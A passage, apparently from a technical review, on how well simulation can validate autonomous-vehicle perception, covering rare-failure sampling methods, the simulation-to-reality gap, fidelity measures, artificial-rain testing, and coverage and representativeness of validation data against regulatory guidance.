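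Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this properly requires physical tests. A cheaper check, which they regard as less effective, is to compare the size and distribution of the errors. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that error models of lidar detectors produced driving results similar to those of the detectors themselves, with less computation. The comparison used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so it shows that the models can replace simulated lidar but not whether they match real lidar.

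### How much of the vehicle is real

Developers also choose how much of the real vehicle to include in a test. In model-in-the-loop testing, both the driving logic and its surroundings are computer models. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects physical equipment, such as the vehicle's onboard computer, to simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car drives among objects that are partly or wholly virtual.

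Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these names do not specify which components are real, and they describe six components separately: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, localization, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer with its driving software. For example, a test in which a real car on an empty track brakes for a virtual pedestrian provides good evidence about the car's brakes and processing delays. But if the engineers inserted the pedestrian into the camera images, the test is no better evidence that the car can detect people than a software-in-the-loop test with the same images.

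For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test. Eight described some form of in-the-loop testing. They use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or dangerous ones, then add real hardware, test tracks and public roads, and often return to simulation when the software changes. One interviewee said that software simulation can be enough to check some functions but cannot expose hardware faults or delays. Another said that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer.

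The practitioners interviewed judge a simulator by the purpose of the test, so one that is good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They found perception particularly difficult to test because so many features of the surroundings affect it and because its errors carry over into planning and control. Two cited lighting, shadows and sensor effects as expensive or difficult to reproduce. Interviewees saw promise in Gaussian splatting and world models, but said that splatting is still poor at reproducing materials, reflections and objects that change shape, as a pedestrian does when walking.

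None of the nine participants in Song and colleagues' study reported an established way to decide when simulated scenarios are realistic or complete enough. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts. They also relied on what participants told them and did not observe the companies' tests.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Developers use simulation both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the first use falsification. A search program runs a scenario, measures how close the run came to a failure (for example, by the smallest distance to a pedestrian), and changes the scenario to bring the next run closer. It might move the pedestrian's starting point, dim the lights or place a van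 in front of them. This search does not require information about how common such scenes are.

A simulator can be inaccurate and still be useful for finding failures. Suppose it renders dark coats too brightly, so that the detector misses half as many people wearing them as it would on the road. The search can still find cases in which the vehicle hits someone. Engineers can examine each case, restage it with a dummy on a test track, and discard it if a fault in the simulator caused it. One interviewee in the study by Song and colleagues said that automatically generated critical scenarios can be unrealistic, which wastes effort but does not make the real failures found less valuable.

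If the developer uses the same simulator to estimate the failure rate, the result is half the true value, and nothing in the output indicates the error. To estimate the rate correctly, the simulator must model ordinary runs as accurately as failures, with the correct frequency of each condition and the correct probability of perception errors in each. The estimate omits failures that the simulator cannot produce, such as those caused by a kind of glare it does not model.

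The results of a search cannot be used to estimate the failure rate. If a search finds 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 5% reflects how hard the program looked for them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. The 50 crashes may therefore all be versions of one, leaving the developer unaware of any others. A search that finds no crashes is weak evidence of safety, because that result also depends on how hard the program looked.

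### Estimating a rare failure rate

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability μ is to simulate N runs, with conditions occurring as often as expected in real operation, and divide the number of failures by N. When μ is small, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(Nμ). For an error of 10%, Nμ must be 100, so the simulation must produce about 100 failures. If μ is one in a million, that takes 10⁸ runs. At ten seconds a run, a single computer simulating in real time would need about 32 years.

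Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th run, I(xᵢ) is 1 if that run fails and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of such a run in real operation, and q is its probability in the altered simulation. The ratio p/q is the run's weight. A failure that the simulation made 5,000 times more common than it really is counts as one five-thousandth of a failure.

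Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves a person in dark clothes crossing an unlit road, and that the vehicle hits 1% of these people and never hits anyone else. The true crash probability is then one in a million per encounter. The developer makes these crossings half of the simulated encounters, so each crossing has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 will be dark crossings and about 100 will end in a crash. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, with a 10% error. Plain sampling needs 100 million runs to achieve the same error.

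The simulation cannot check the figure of one in 10,000, which is an input to the calculation. If dark crossings actually make up one encounter in 1,000, the crash probability is ten times higher, but the developer would still observe 100 crashes and report a probability of one in a million. Further runs would only narrow the error margin around the wrong value.

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, distinguish between the uncertainty due to a limited number of runs and the uncertainty in the frequencies themselves. A developer who ignores the second is likely to report too narrow a confidence interval. Suppose the frequency of one in 10,000 comes from five dark crossings in 50,000 recorded encounters. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is then 0.3 to 2.3 in 10,000. The crash probability could therefore be anywhere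 from 0.3 to 2.3 in a million, whereas the simulation alone would suggest a range of 0.8 to 1.2 in a million.

Huang and colleagues calculate this wider range without additional simulation. They repeatedly resample the recorded data, each time re-estimating the frequencies and reweighting the existing runs. Their method assumes that the traffic model has the right form and only its numbers are uncertain. If the model includes nobody pushing a bicycle, p is zero for all such encounters, and reweighting cannot include them in the estimate.

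Choosing q is also difficult. The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to how often each kind really occurs, but calculating it requires the probability the developer wants to know. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) approximate it in steps. They run a batch of simulations, select the most dangerous runs, shift q towards them, and repeat with a stricter definition of danger. On a simulated highway, with rendered sensor data and a complete driving system, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. They stress that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the developer can also estimate the real frequencies of road conditions and driver behaviour.

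In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) show the effect a poor choice of q can have. They simulated one car following another at 70 km/h until the front car braked. In each frame, an error model fitted to a camera-based detector's results on KITTI determined whether the rear car detected the front car.

| How they sampled | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
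|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies from the error model | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector misses half of all frames | 100 | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector misses half of all frames | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Step-by-step choice of q | 100, after about 1,100 to find q | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Simulating misses in half of all frames produces many crashes, but nearly all of these runs include long series of misses at distances where they make no difference. Such runs are extremely unlikely in reality, so their weights are close to zero and a few less unlikely runs determine the result. The step-by-step method learned to cause misses mainly when the cars were close together. The cruder method's estimate was some 33 orders of magnitude lower than the step-by-step method's. Repeating the 100-run test ten times would not have exposed the problem, because the cruder method's standard error was less than a fifth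 of its estimate.

According to *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), the step-by-step method is not guaranteed to find a good q either. The paper proposes splitting instead. The developer starts with ordinary runs, keeps those that came closest to a failure, generates variations of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of passing each threshold. For example, if there are six thresholds and one in ten runs passes at each stage, the failure probability is one in a million. In the paper's tests, splitting outperformed both plain sampling and importance sampling.

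No sampling method corrects the error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that their error model gives accurate probabilities, and acknowledge that the KITTI labels it uses omit the time of day, the weather and reflections from the road. Their model, like the formula of Salay and colleagues, also treats misses in successive frames as independent once the position, type and visibility of the car ahead are known. It therefore leaves out any car that the detector would miss in every frame, which is why the estimate is as low as 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

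## Whether simulated results hold on real roads

All these sampling methods estimate how often a vehicle fails in the simulator. Whether it fails as often on the road, and in the same situations, depends on the reality gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of this gap, describe two kinds of harm it can do. False confidence arises when real failures do not appear in simulation, so that the developer puts a dangerous vehicle into traffic. False alarms arise when simulated failures do not occur in reality, so that engineers spend their time on faults of the simulator. (A false alarm here is a wrong test result, unlike the false detections discussed earlier.)

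### Counting the failures that coincide

Suppose a developer runs the same 200 scenes in the simulator and on a test track, matching the road, the people and their movements as closely as possible. The vehicle fails in 10 scenes in the simulator and 12 on the track, but only 4 scenes cause it to fail in both.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 6 | 10 |
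| Passes in simulation | 8 | 182 | 190 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The simulated and real failure rates are close, at 5% and 6%, but the simulator did not predict 8 of the 12 real failures, and 6 of its own 10 failures were false alarms. The rates are close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and with a different mix of scenes they could differ more. Suppose half the scenes are at night, all 8 unpredicted failures happen at night, all 6 false alarms happen by day, and the 4 correctly predicted failures are split evenly between the two. The failure rate at night is then 2% in simulation and 10% on real roads.

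The share of scenes with the same result in simulation and reality is no better a measure. The results agree in 186 of the 200 scenes, or 93%, but a useless simulator in which the vehicle passed every scene would agree with reality in 188.

This simulator would still help engineers find faults, since a scene that fails in simulation has a 40% chance of failing in reality, compared with about 4% for a scene that passes. But restaging only the simulated failures in reality cannot reveal false confidence, because the eight unpredicted failures are among the 190 scenes that passed. To find them, the developer has to restage some of those scenes too.

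One simulated run and one real run per scene may not be enough to check a simulator, since the result can vary from run to run. If a vehicle fails half the time in some scene, even a perfect simulator would match any particular real run only half the time. The developer then has to repeat the scene several times both in simulation and on the road and compare the failure rates.

### What a fidelity score compares

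Real failures are scarce, so researchers usually measure something easier to observe. Fidelity is how accurately a simulation reproduces a chosen property of the real thing, and the choice matters a lot.

The simplest comparison is between simulated and real images. One common score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches and equals 1 for identical images. Other scores average the difference between corresponding pixels or use a neural network trained to imitate human judgements of likeness. All of these scores cover the whole image, but a pedestrian 60 m away might fill only 150 of its 470,000 pixels. A simulator could therefore draw the pedestrian completely wrong with little effect on the score, while wrongly drawn clouds could lower the score without affecting any detector.

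Engineers can avoid this problem by running the same perception model on the real and simulated images and comparing its outputs. If the model marks an area, such as the drivable road, they can divide the area marked in both outputs by the area marked in either. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Such a score reflects the differences that affect that model's output, but most pairs of images show easy scenes that the model handles correctly in both versions. High average agreement on those scenes is weak evidence that the model will make the same mistakes on difficult ones.

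Researchers can also compare a network's internal features, the numbers its intermediate layers calculate. Two images may produce the same output but very different features, which can be an early sign of a problem. However, many features have little influence on the output, so a difference in them may be harmless.

Safety-relevant results, such as dangerous misses, the smallest time to collision, and crashes, come closest to what a safety case needs. But a developer needs to run many matched tests before enough failures occur to compare.

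The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that this last step is rare. They searched for peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onward and selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Among the selected studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, 96 compared driving behaviour, and only 34 reported crashes or other safety outcomes. Only 61 combined more than one kind of measure, which is the minimum for finding out whether a difference in the images leads to a difference in the driving.

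About three-quarters of the studies (179) proposed a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and 15 of those did not properly test whether it worked. Of all the studies, 132 compared the two directly, though often using recorded data. Only 50 used a reference in which the scene, sensing and vehicle control were all real and that included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware. These counts exclude companies' unpublished tests and do not measure the size of the gap.

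### Right output, wrong reason

A perception model can produce the same output for a real and a simulated image while relying on different parts of them. For example, a steering network might use the lane markings in the real image and the edge of the sky in the simulated one. The matching outputs would then be a coincidence and might not match in another scene. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called decisive-feature fidelity to detect this problem.

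For each image, a program looks for a small change that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The places where it has to alter the image most are those on which the output depends most. The program averages the size of the changes within each cell of a 16 × 16 grid, and then compares the grid for the real image with the grid for the synthetic one:

D = (1/256) Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)²

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the values in cell i for the real and the synthetic image. A small D means that the model relied on similar parts of both.

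Safaei and colleagues tested the measure on 96 photographs from KITTI and their counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of the same scenes with the same camera path. They trained ten image generators to produce further synthetic versions, and ran three perception models on the results without retraining the models. One model predicted the steering angle, one marked the drivable area, and one marked the lane lines.

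If matching outputs implied matching evidence, output agreement would have a strong negative correlation with D. The rank correlations, which range from −1 to +1, were much weaker than that:

| Model | Correlation of output agreement with D | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 |

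For steering, the correlation even has the wrong sign. Neither a learned image-similarity score nor the distance between internal features did much better, with correlations of at most 0.22 and 0.20 in absolute value, respectively. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, the correlation between output agreement and D was close to zero for all three models.

Because the weak correlations could mean that D measures nothing useful, Safaei and colleagues tested it on two retrained copies of the steering model. One copy learned to read the correct angle from a small patch added to the corner of the image, while the other had to keep using the road. When the patch matched the original model's answer, both copies agreed with the original equally well, but D between the original and the patch-reading copy was 2.1 times D between the original and the road-reading copy. At least for steering, the method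 can therefore detect that a model reached its answer for the wrong reason, even when the output doesn't show it. A similar test for the other two models did not work.

The measure also depends heavily on how the program finds the decisive parts. A second, simpler method gave distances that agreed closely with the first set for drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11), so the score for a particular image is hard to interpret for those last two models. Three of the ten generators also produced visibly poor images. The image scores compared the generators' output with the Virtual KITTI version instead of the photograph, so the study provides little evidence about how well likeness to a real photograph would have worked.

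None of the three models detects pedestrians, and the experiment covers single camera images without lidar, movement or braking. It also did not test whether a large D predicts failures on the road. Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure to reject or re-examine simulated evidence, and say that a low value does not certify a simulator. The measure takes about one second per image and model, which is fast enough for that use.

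### The same tests in four set-ups

A more direct approach is to drive the same course in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a model car carrying a camera and a short-range depth sensor that served as its lidar. They drove it around indoor tracks with obstacles, then repeated the runs as software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests, both of which used only simulated sensor data. They also ran mixed-reality tests, in which the car used its real sensors and a program inserted virtual objects into the sensor data.

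They tested two driving systems. The camera system was a single end-to-end neural network trained on real laps. The lidar system grouped the measured points into obstacles and planned a path around them. On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections. On the hard course, one obstacle stood on a turn and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a background that was not in the camera network's training data. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

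| System and course | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

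Both harms appeared on the hard course. Simulation produced false alarms for the camera system, which failed every simulated run and no real one. It produced false confidence in the lidar system, which never failed in simulation but failed half the time in the real car. A simulator's errors can also vary in direction, even for the same system. The camera system did worse in simulation than in reality on the hard course but better in the new room, so a developer could not have corrected for the gap by adding a fixed safety margin.

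The researchers traced the lidar failures to perception. When they repeated the hard course and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, neither the real nor the simulated car failed in eight runs. The simulated car's movement was also inaccurate. At the same throttle settings, it travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were far too tight. Using the real car in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests removed nearly all of this error, but the camera system still failed every run on the hard course. The lidar system failed twice, but at a different obstacle than in the real-world tests.

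Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every case. Its images were also much closer to the real ones, with an SSIM of 0.93 for scenes with obstacles, compared with 0.21 for full simulation. Here image likeness and driving results did improve together, although most of each mixed-reality image came from the real camera. The method needs a real car driving in real time, so it cannot supply the millions of runs that developers use simulation for.

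The numbers are small. If the camera system were equally likely to fail in both settings, a split as uneven as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. The lidar system's split, 4 of 8 against 0 of 8, would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence of false confidence for that system relies more on the test with true obstacle positions. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not photorealistic and that this may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but their experiment cannot confirm this.

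### Artificial rain

Physical tests can also have a reality gap. To test sensors in rain without waiting for the weather, developers drive through halls or outdoor tracks where nozzles spray water from above. The sensor and target are real, but the rain is artificial, and operators usually describe it only by its nominal intensity in millimetres per hour.

The nominal rain intensity can differ considerably from the rain actually produced. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at CARISSMA, a German test facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. They also describe an experiment at another facility in which a lidar received fewer points from its target as the rain grew heavier, but more again at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the increase to changes in the nozzles and the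 drops. Someone who knew only the nominal intensity might have concluded that the lidar works better in extreme rain than in heavy rain.

Xia and colleagues used a laser instrument to measure the size and fall speed of spray drops at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long, with the system set to "drizzle". Average intensity varied from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h between different lines along the lane, so two cars driving side by side would have been tested in different rain. The spray also contained many small, slow drops, whereas in natural rain larger drops fall faster.

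The researchers then used a year of measurements from Zhengzhou, China, with more than 10,000 one-minute samples, to work out which natural rainfall each path most resembled. They compared the mix of drop sizes and speeds at each point with natural rain of similar intensity, and gave more weight to the realistic points when averaging the intensity along the path. They also placed a dummy 20 m from a lidar and compared the number and strength of the returns with those from the same type of lidar and target in real rain. Readings outside the natural range increased the uncertainty of the result.

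The two best paths were equivalent to natural rain of 11.54 ± 0.31 mm/h and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h, with realism scores of 0.43 and 0.46 respectively. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match, so even these paths differed noticeably from the natural average. The narrow error margins describe only the uncertainty of each path's average. Intensity at individual points on the first path varied more, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. The drop measurements for the second path were interpolated from its neighbours.

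This method describes the test to a developer much better than the word "drizzle" does. It does not show that a detector would miss the same pedestrians in the spray as in natural rain, because the comparison covers only the lidar returns from one dummy. The natural samples also only go up to 20 mm/h, while the CARISSMA system can produce about 104 mm/h, so there was no natural rain to compare with the downpours that are hardest to catch on a public road.

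### A 99.7% realistic simulator

In 2025 Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, announced that its simulator was 99.7% realistic. The company based this figure on a comparison between the path of a real truck and that of a simulated truck running the same driving software in a matching situation. The figure measures how closely the two paths matched, not the share of real failures that the simulator predicts.

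Comparing paths captures the combined effect of sensing, software, delays and vehicle movement, which comparing images does not. But many perception errors don't change the path. If the real truck loses track of a pedestrian on the pavement for a second and the simulated one does not, both drive straight on and the paths match. The same error would matter if the pedestrian were about to step into the road. Average agreement also gives little weight to rare events. If one encounter in 10,000 went completely differently in simulation, the average would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

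The UN takes a broader view of what makes a simulator trustworthy. Before it adopted the rules of June 2026, with their credibility criteria for virtual tools, it had worked out what credibility involves in guidelines for its New Assessment/Test Method, an approach that, as Xia and colleagues note, combines virtual tests with tests on tracks and roads. The guidelines name five properties:

- *Capability* is what the tool can model, and the risks that come with its limits.
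- *Accuracy* is how closely its results reproduce measured data.
- *Correctness* concerns the soundness of its data and algorithms.
- *Usability* includes the training and experience that its operators need.
- *Fitness for purpose* is its suitability for the particular driving system and ODD.

A manufacturer documents a simulation tool's assumptions and the origin of its data, checks the code for errors, and compares simulated results with physical tests. The manufacturer has to define how closely the two must match for the intended use, and the authority has to judge whether that is close enough, because the guidelines do not set one permissible difference for all tools.

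Fitness for purpose is the hardest of the five to meet for perception, because a manufacturer that has validated a tool for testing brakes has to validate it again before using it to test cameras.

### From common scenes to rare ones

Developers mostly need simulation for situations they seldom observe, but it is easiest to validate on common ones. Agreement on common scenes does not show that a simulator is valid for rare ones. In the model-car tests, simulation and reality agreed in every run on the easy course for both driving systems, so a developer who tested only that course would have approved the simulator. With the obstacles at a turn instead, the simulator predicted failures that did not happen in reality for one system and missed real failures for the other.

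Collecting more ordinary scenes does not help much. In the earlier example, one encounter in 10,000 involves a person in dark clothes crossing an unlit road. A random sample of 10,000 matched encounters would contain one such crossing on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. The simulator could therefore be wrong about every such crossing and still agree with reality almost perfectly.

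There is a reasonable physical argument for extending validation beyond the scenes tested. A laser pulse reflects off dark cloth the same way in common and rare scenes. If a developer has measured that reflection at many distances and angles and confirmed that the simulator reproduces it, they have grounds to trust the simulated lidar signal from a pedestrian in a dark coat on a street nobody has recorded. The argument is weaker when several effects combine, such as when the coat is wet and an oncoming headlight shines into the camera. It is weaker still for a generative world model, which has no separate reflection model that an engineer could check. Even an accurate simulated signal may contain a small error that the detector is sensitive to.

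The better option is to validate the simulator on the rare condition itself. Dark crossings are rare in traffic, but a developer can stage them with a dummy on a closed road as often as the budget allows. In the example, the vehicle hits 1% of the people who cross in the dark, so 3,000 staged crossings would produce about 30 real failures to compare with the simulated ones. Observing 30 such failures in ordinary traffic would take about 30 million encounters.

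Staging works well here because the condition is rare but failure within it is fairly common. If the vehicle failed in only one dark crossing in a million, the developer would again need the long testing times that made simulation attractive. By the 3/n rule, 300 staged crossings without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 1%, whatever the simulator predicts. The test also depends on how well a dummy imitates a person and sprayed water imitates rain, and the developer can only stage conditions that someone has thought to list.

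## Comparing validation data with the road by listed conditions

A list of conditions is also the basis for one way of arguing that validation data resemble real operation. The developer works through six steps:

1. List the attributes of the ODD and the values each can take. ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs, provides a taxonomy of scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic).
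2. Estimate how often each value occurs in operation, alone and together with others.
3. Label the validation data with the same attributes.
4. Compare the two sets of frequencies.
5. Fill the gaps with new recordings, staged tests or simulation.
6. Report the error rate for each condition as well as the average.

It is hard to know how often a vehicle will meet each condition before it is in service. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) mentions a framework that takes these frequencies from OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Those sources describe ordinary traffic, but a robotaxi drives where and when people order it. Validation data can also lack the necessary labels. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledged that KITTI's labels omit the time of day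 and the weather, so a developer would have to add both before comparing the data with the road on those conditions.

ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle may actually meet, which is often broader. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare frequencies only where the two overlap, so their comparison does not cover conditions the vehicle meets outside its ODD.

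### Coverage without representativeness, and the reverse

Coverage is the share of the listed conditions, or combinations of them, that the validation data contain. Representativeness is how closely the frequency of those conditions in the data matches their frequency in operation. A hundred staged encounters in every listed condition would give full coverage but would not be representative, because snow would be as common in the data as sunshine. A random sample of operating encounters would be representative but could easily miss a rare condition.

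Validation data can easily cover each value separately, because rain, darkness and a pushed bicycle can appear in different recordings, but covering their combinations is hard. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Some are impossible or lie outside the ODD, but testing each of the others a hundred times could still take tens of millions of encounters.

Pairwise coverage requires only that every two values from different attributes occur together somewhere in the data. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. One scene contains 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover them all.

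Such a set can still leave out a combination of conditions that makes the detector fail. Suppose a detector misses people only when they wear dark clothes at night in the rain. One scene with dark clothes at night, another with dark clothes in daytime rain and a third with light clothes in night rain cover all three pairs without triggering the failure. Any three attributes have 64 combinations of values, so a set of 30 scenes lacks at least 34 of them. A single example of a pair is also far too little data to measure an error rate.

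### Reweighting by condition

A developer who has measured the error rate in each condition can weight each rate by that condition's share of operation, so the validation data need not have the same mix of conditions as the road. The following example uses only two conditions, with an exaggerated amount of rain.

| | Miss rate | Share of validation data | Share of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
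| Night rain | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall miss rate | | 0.29% | 0.86% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but its overall miss rate is three times higher on the road than in the validation data.

Reweighting corrects the average but makes it less certain. If the validation data contain 10,000 independent encounters, only 1,000 are in night rain, and these produce about 20 misses. The standard error of the 0.86% estimate is then 0.18 percentage points, nearly all of it from those 1,000 encounters. If 4,000 of the 10,000 encounters were in night rain, matching the share found in operation, the standard error would be 0.09 points. With 7,500 it would be 0.07. A set that deliberately overrepresents the difficult condition therefore gives a more precise estimate than a representative one.

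The data still have to be representative within each condition. Suppose all the recordings of night rain show drizzle, but half of the night rain in operation is heavy and makes the detector miss 6% of pedestrians. The true miss rate in night rain is then 4%, and the overall rate is 1.66%. The developer would still report 0.86%, because both kinds of rain have the same label.

If a condition is missing from the data, the developer can assume the worst and count every encounter with it as a failure, but that assumption usually rules out a very strict claim. If the untested condition makes up one encounter in 10,000, the assumed failure rate is at least 1,000 times the example claim's limit of one failure in 10 million.

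### When the operating frequencies are uncertain

The 60/40 split in the example is itself an estimate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a method that carries doubt about such estimates into the representativeness score. An assessor states a prior belief about the frequency y of each combination of conditions, and a strength n₀, the number of observations that the belief is worth. If k of n observed operating encounters then fall into a given combination, its estimated frequency is

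(n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n)

Because an assessor can rarely justify a single value for n₀, the method uses a range and calculates the score at both ends. One of its scores is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the frequencies in the test set and those estimated for operation. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

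The distance between the 90/10 and 60/40 mixes is 0.30. Multiplying it by the difference between the two miss rates, 1.9 percentage points, gives 0.57 points, which equals the gap between 0.29% and 0.86%. With more than two conditions, the distance multiplied by the largest difference between any two conditions' error rates gives an upper limit on the gap.

Suppose the assessor expects night rain in 20% of encounters, gives this belief a strength between 5 and 20, and then observes night rain in 20 of 50 operating encounters. The estimated share is 38% at a strength of 5 and 34% at a strength of 20, so the distance from the validation data is between 0.24 and 0.28.

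This interval is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about how much weight to give the prior belief. The method calculates the score from the average estimate and omits the uncertainty from observing only 50 encounters. Even at a strength of 5, the 95% range for the share of night rain is about 26% to 51%, which gives a reweighted miss rate between 0.6% and 1.1%. The method also assumes that encounters are independent, although a single storm can produce hundreds of similar ones.

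Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate their method on 1,600 artificial scenarios, described by five attributes with two values each. They deliberately overrepresented adverse weather, urban roads, night, heavy traffic and low speeds. The distance was still only 0.0011 to 0.0045, and they call the set highly representative. But the distance almost exactly doubles each time the prior strength doubles, which is what the formula gives if the operating counts have the same proportions as the test set. The close match therefore appears to be built into the example. They warn that test scenarios and operating estimates often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases common to both.

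A real distance of 0.0045 would still be too large to support the specimen claim. Up to 0.45% of operating encounters could involve a condition missing from the validation data, but the claim permits a failure in only 0.00001% of encounters.

### Deriving the boundary from data

This comparison assumes that the developer can specify the limits of the ODD. Experts usually define these limits early in development, but they may not know how the attributes interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the limits later from recordings.

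Each recording becomes a point whose coordinates are measured values, such as speed and rainfall. A bell-shaped function around point i assigns every possible condition x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The program combines these values into

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

For example, if a condition has an affinity of 0.5 with each of two recordings and 0 with all others, its combined affinity is 0.75. The condition belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using recordings held back for the purpose, so that the boundary wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. Points known to lie outside the ODD must stay below a stricter limit. If one does not, the program narrows the function that contributes most to its affinity, and repeats this until every such point is excluded.

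Such a boundary can have gaps and curves. If a vehicle has driven slowly in heavy rain and fast in dry weather, the smallest straight-sided shape around the recordings also includes fairly fast driving in moderate rain, which nobody has recorded. The new method can leave that combination out.

The method merges nearly identical recordings and ignores how many there were, so the boundary shows which conditions the data include but not how often each occurs. If a developer draws the boundary around the validation data, those data will necessarily cover it well. This coverage is not evidence of safety, because the detector may have missed people in those same recordings. If nobody measured the depth of water on the road, a boundary drawn from the data cannot exclude deep water.

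### What aviation expects of the data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aircraft that deals with coverage, which it calls completeness, and representativeness. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes four relevant items, which EASA calls "anticipated" objectives and means of compliance.

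| Item | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | State the quality requirements for training, validation and test data, including completeness and representativeness, and make the data's origin traceable |
| DM-07-2 | Show that the data follow the distribution specified for the system's inputs, for example with a statistical test |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
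| LM-16 | Show pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters |

EASA does not specify how close the distributions must be. Stefani and colleagues applied the representativeness requirement to two neural networks that help aircraft avoid each other. One network advises turns, and the other advises climbs or descents. The inputs are a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, so this ODD is far simpler than that of a camera on a city street. The researchers divided the range of each input into bins and compared the share of the simulated data in each bin with a target share.

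The chi-squared test, one of the methods that EASA names, proved useless here. With 1.97 million rows of data it detects even trivial differences, and it rejected an input that matched its target almost perfectly. The researchers therefore measured the size of the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P log(P/Q)

where P is the target share of a bin and Q is its share of the data. The result is 0 for a perfect match, and it rises steeply where the target requires data and there are hardly any.

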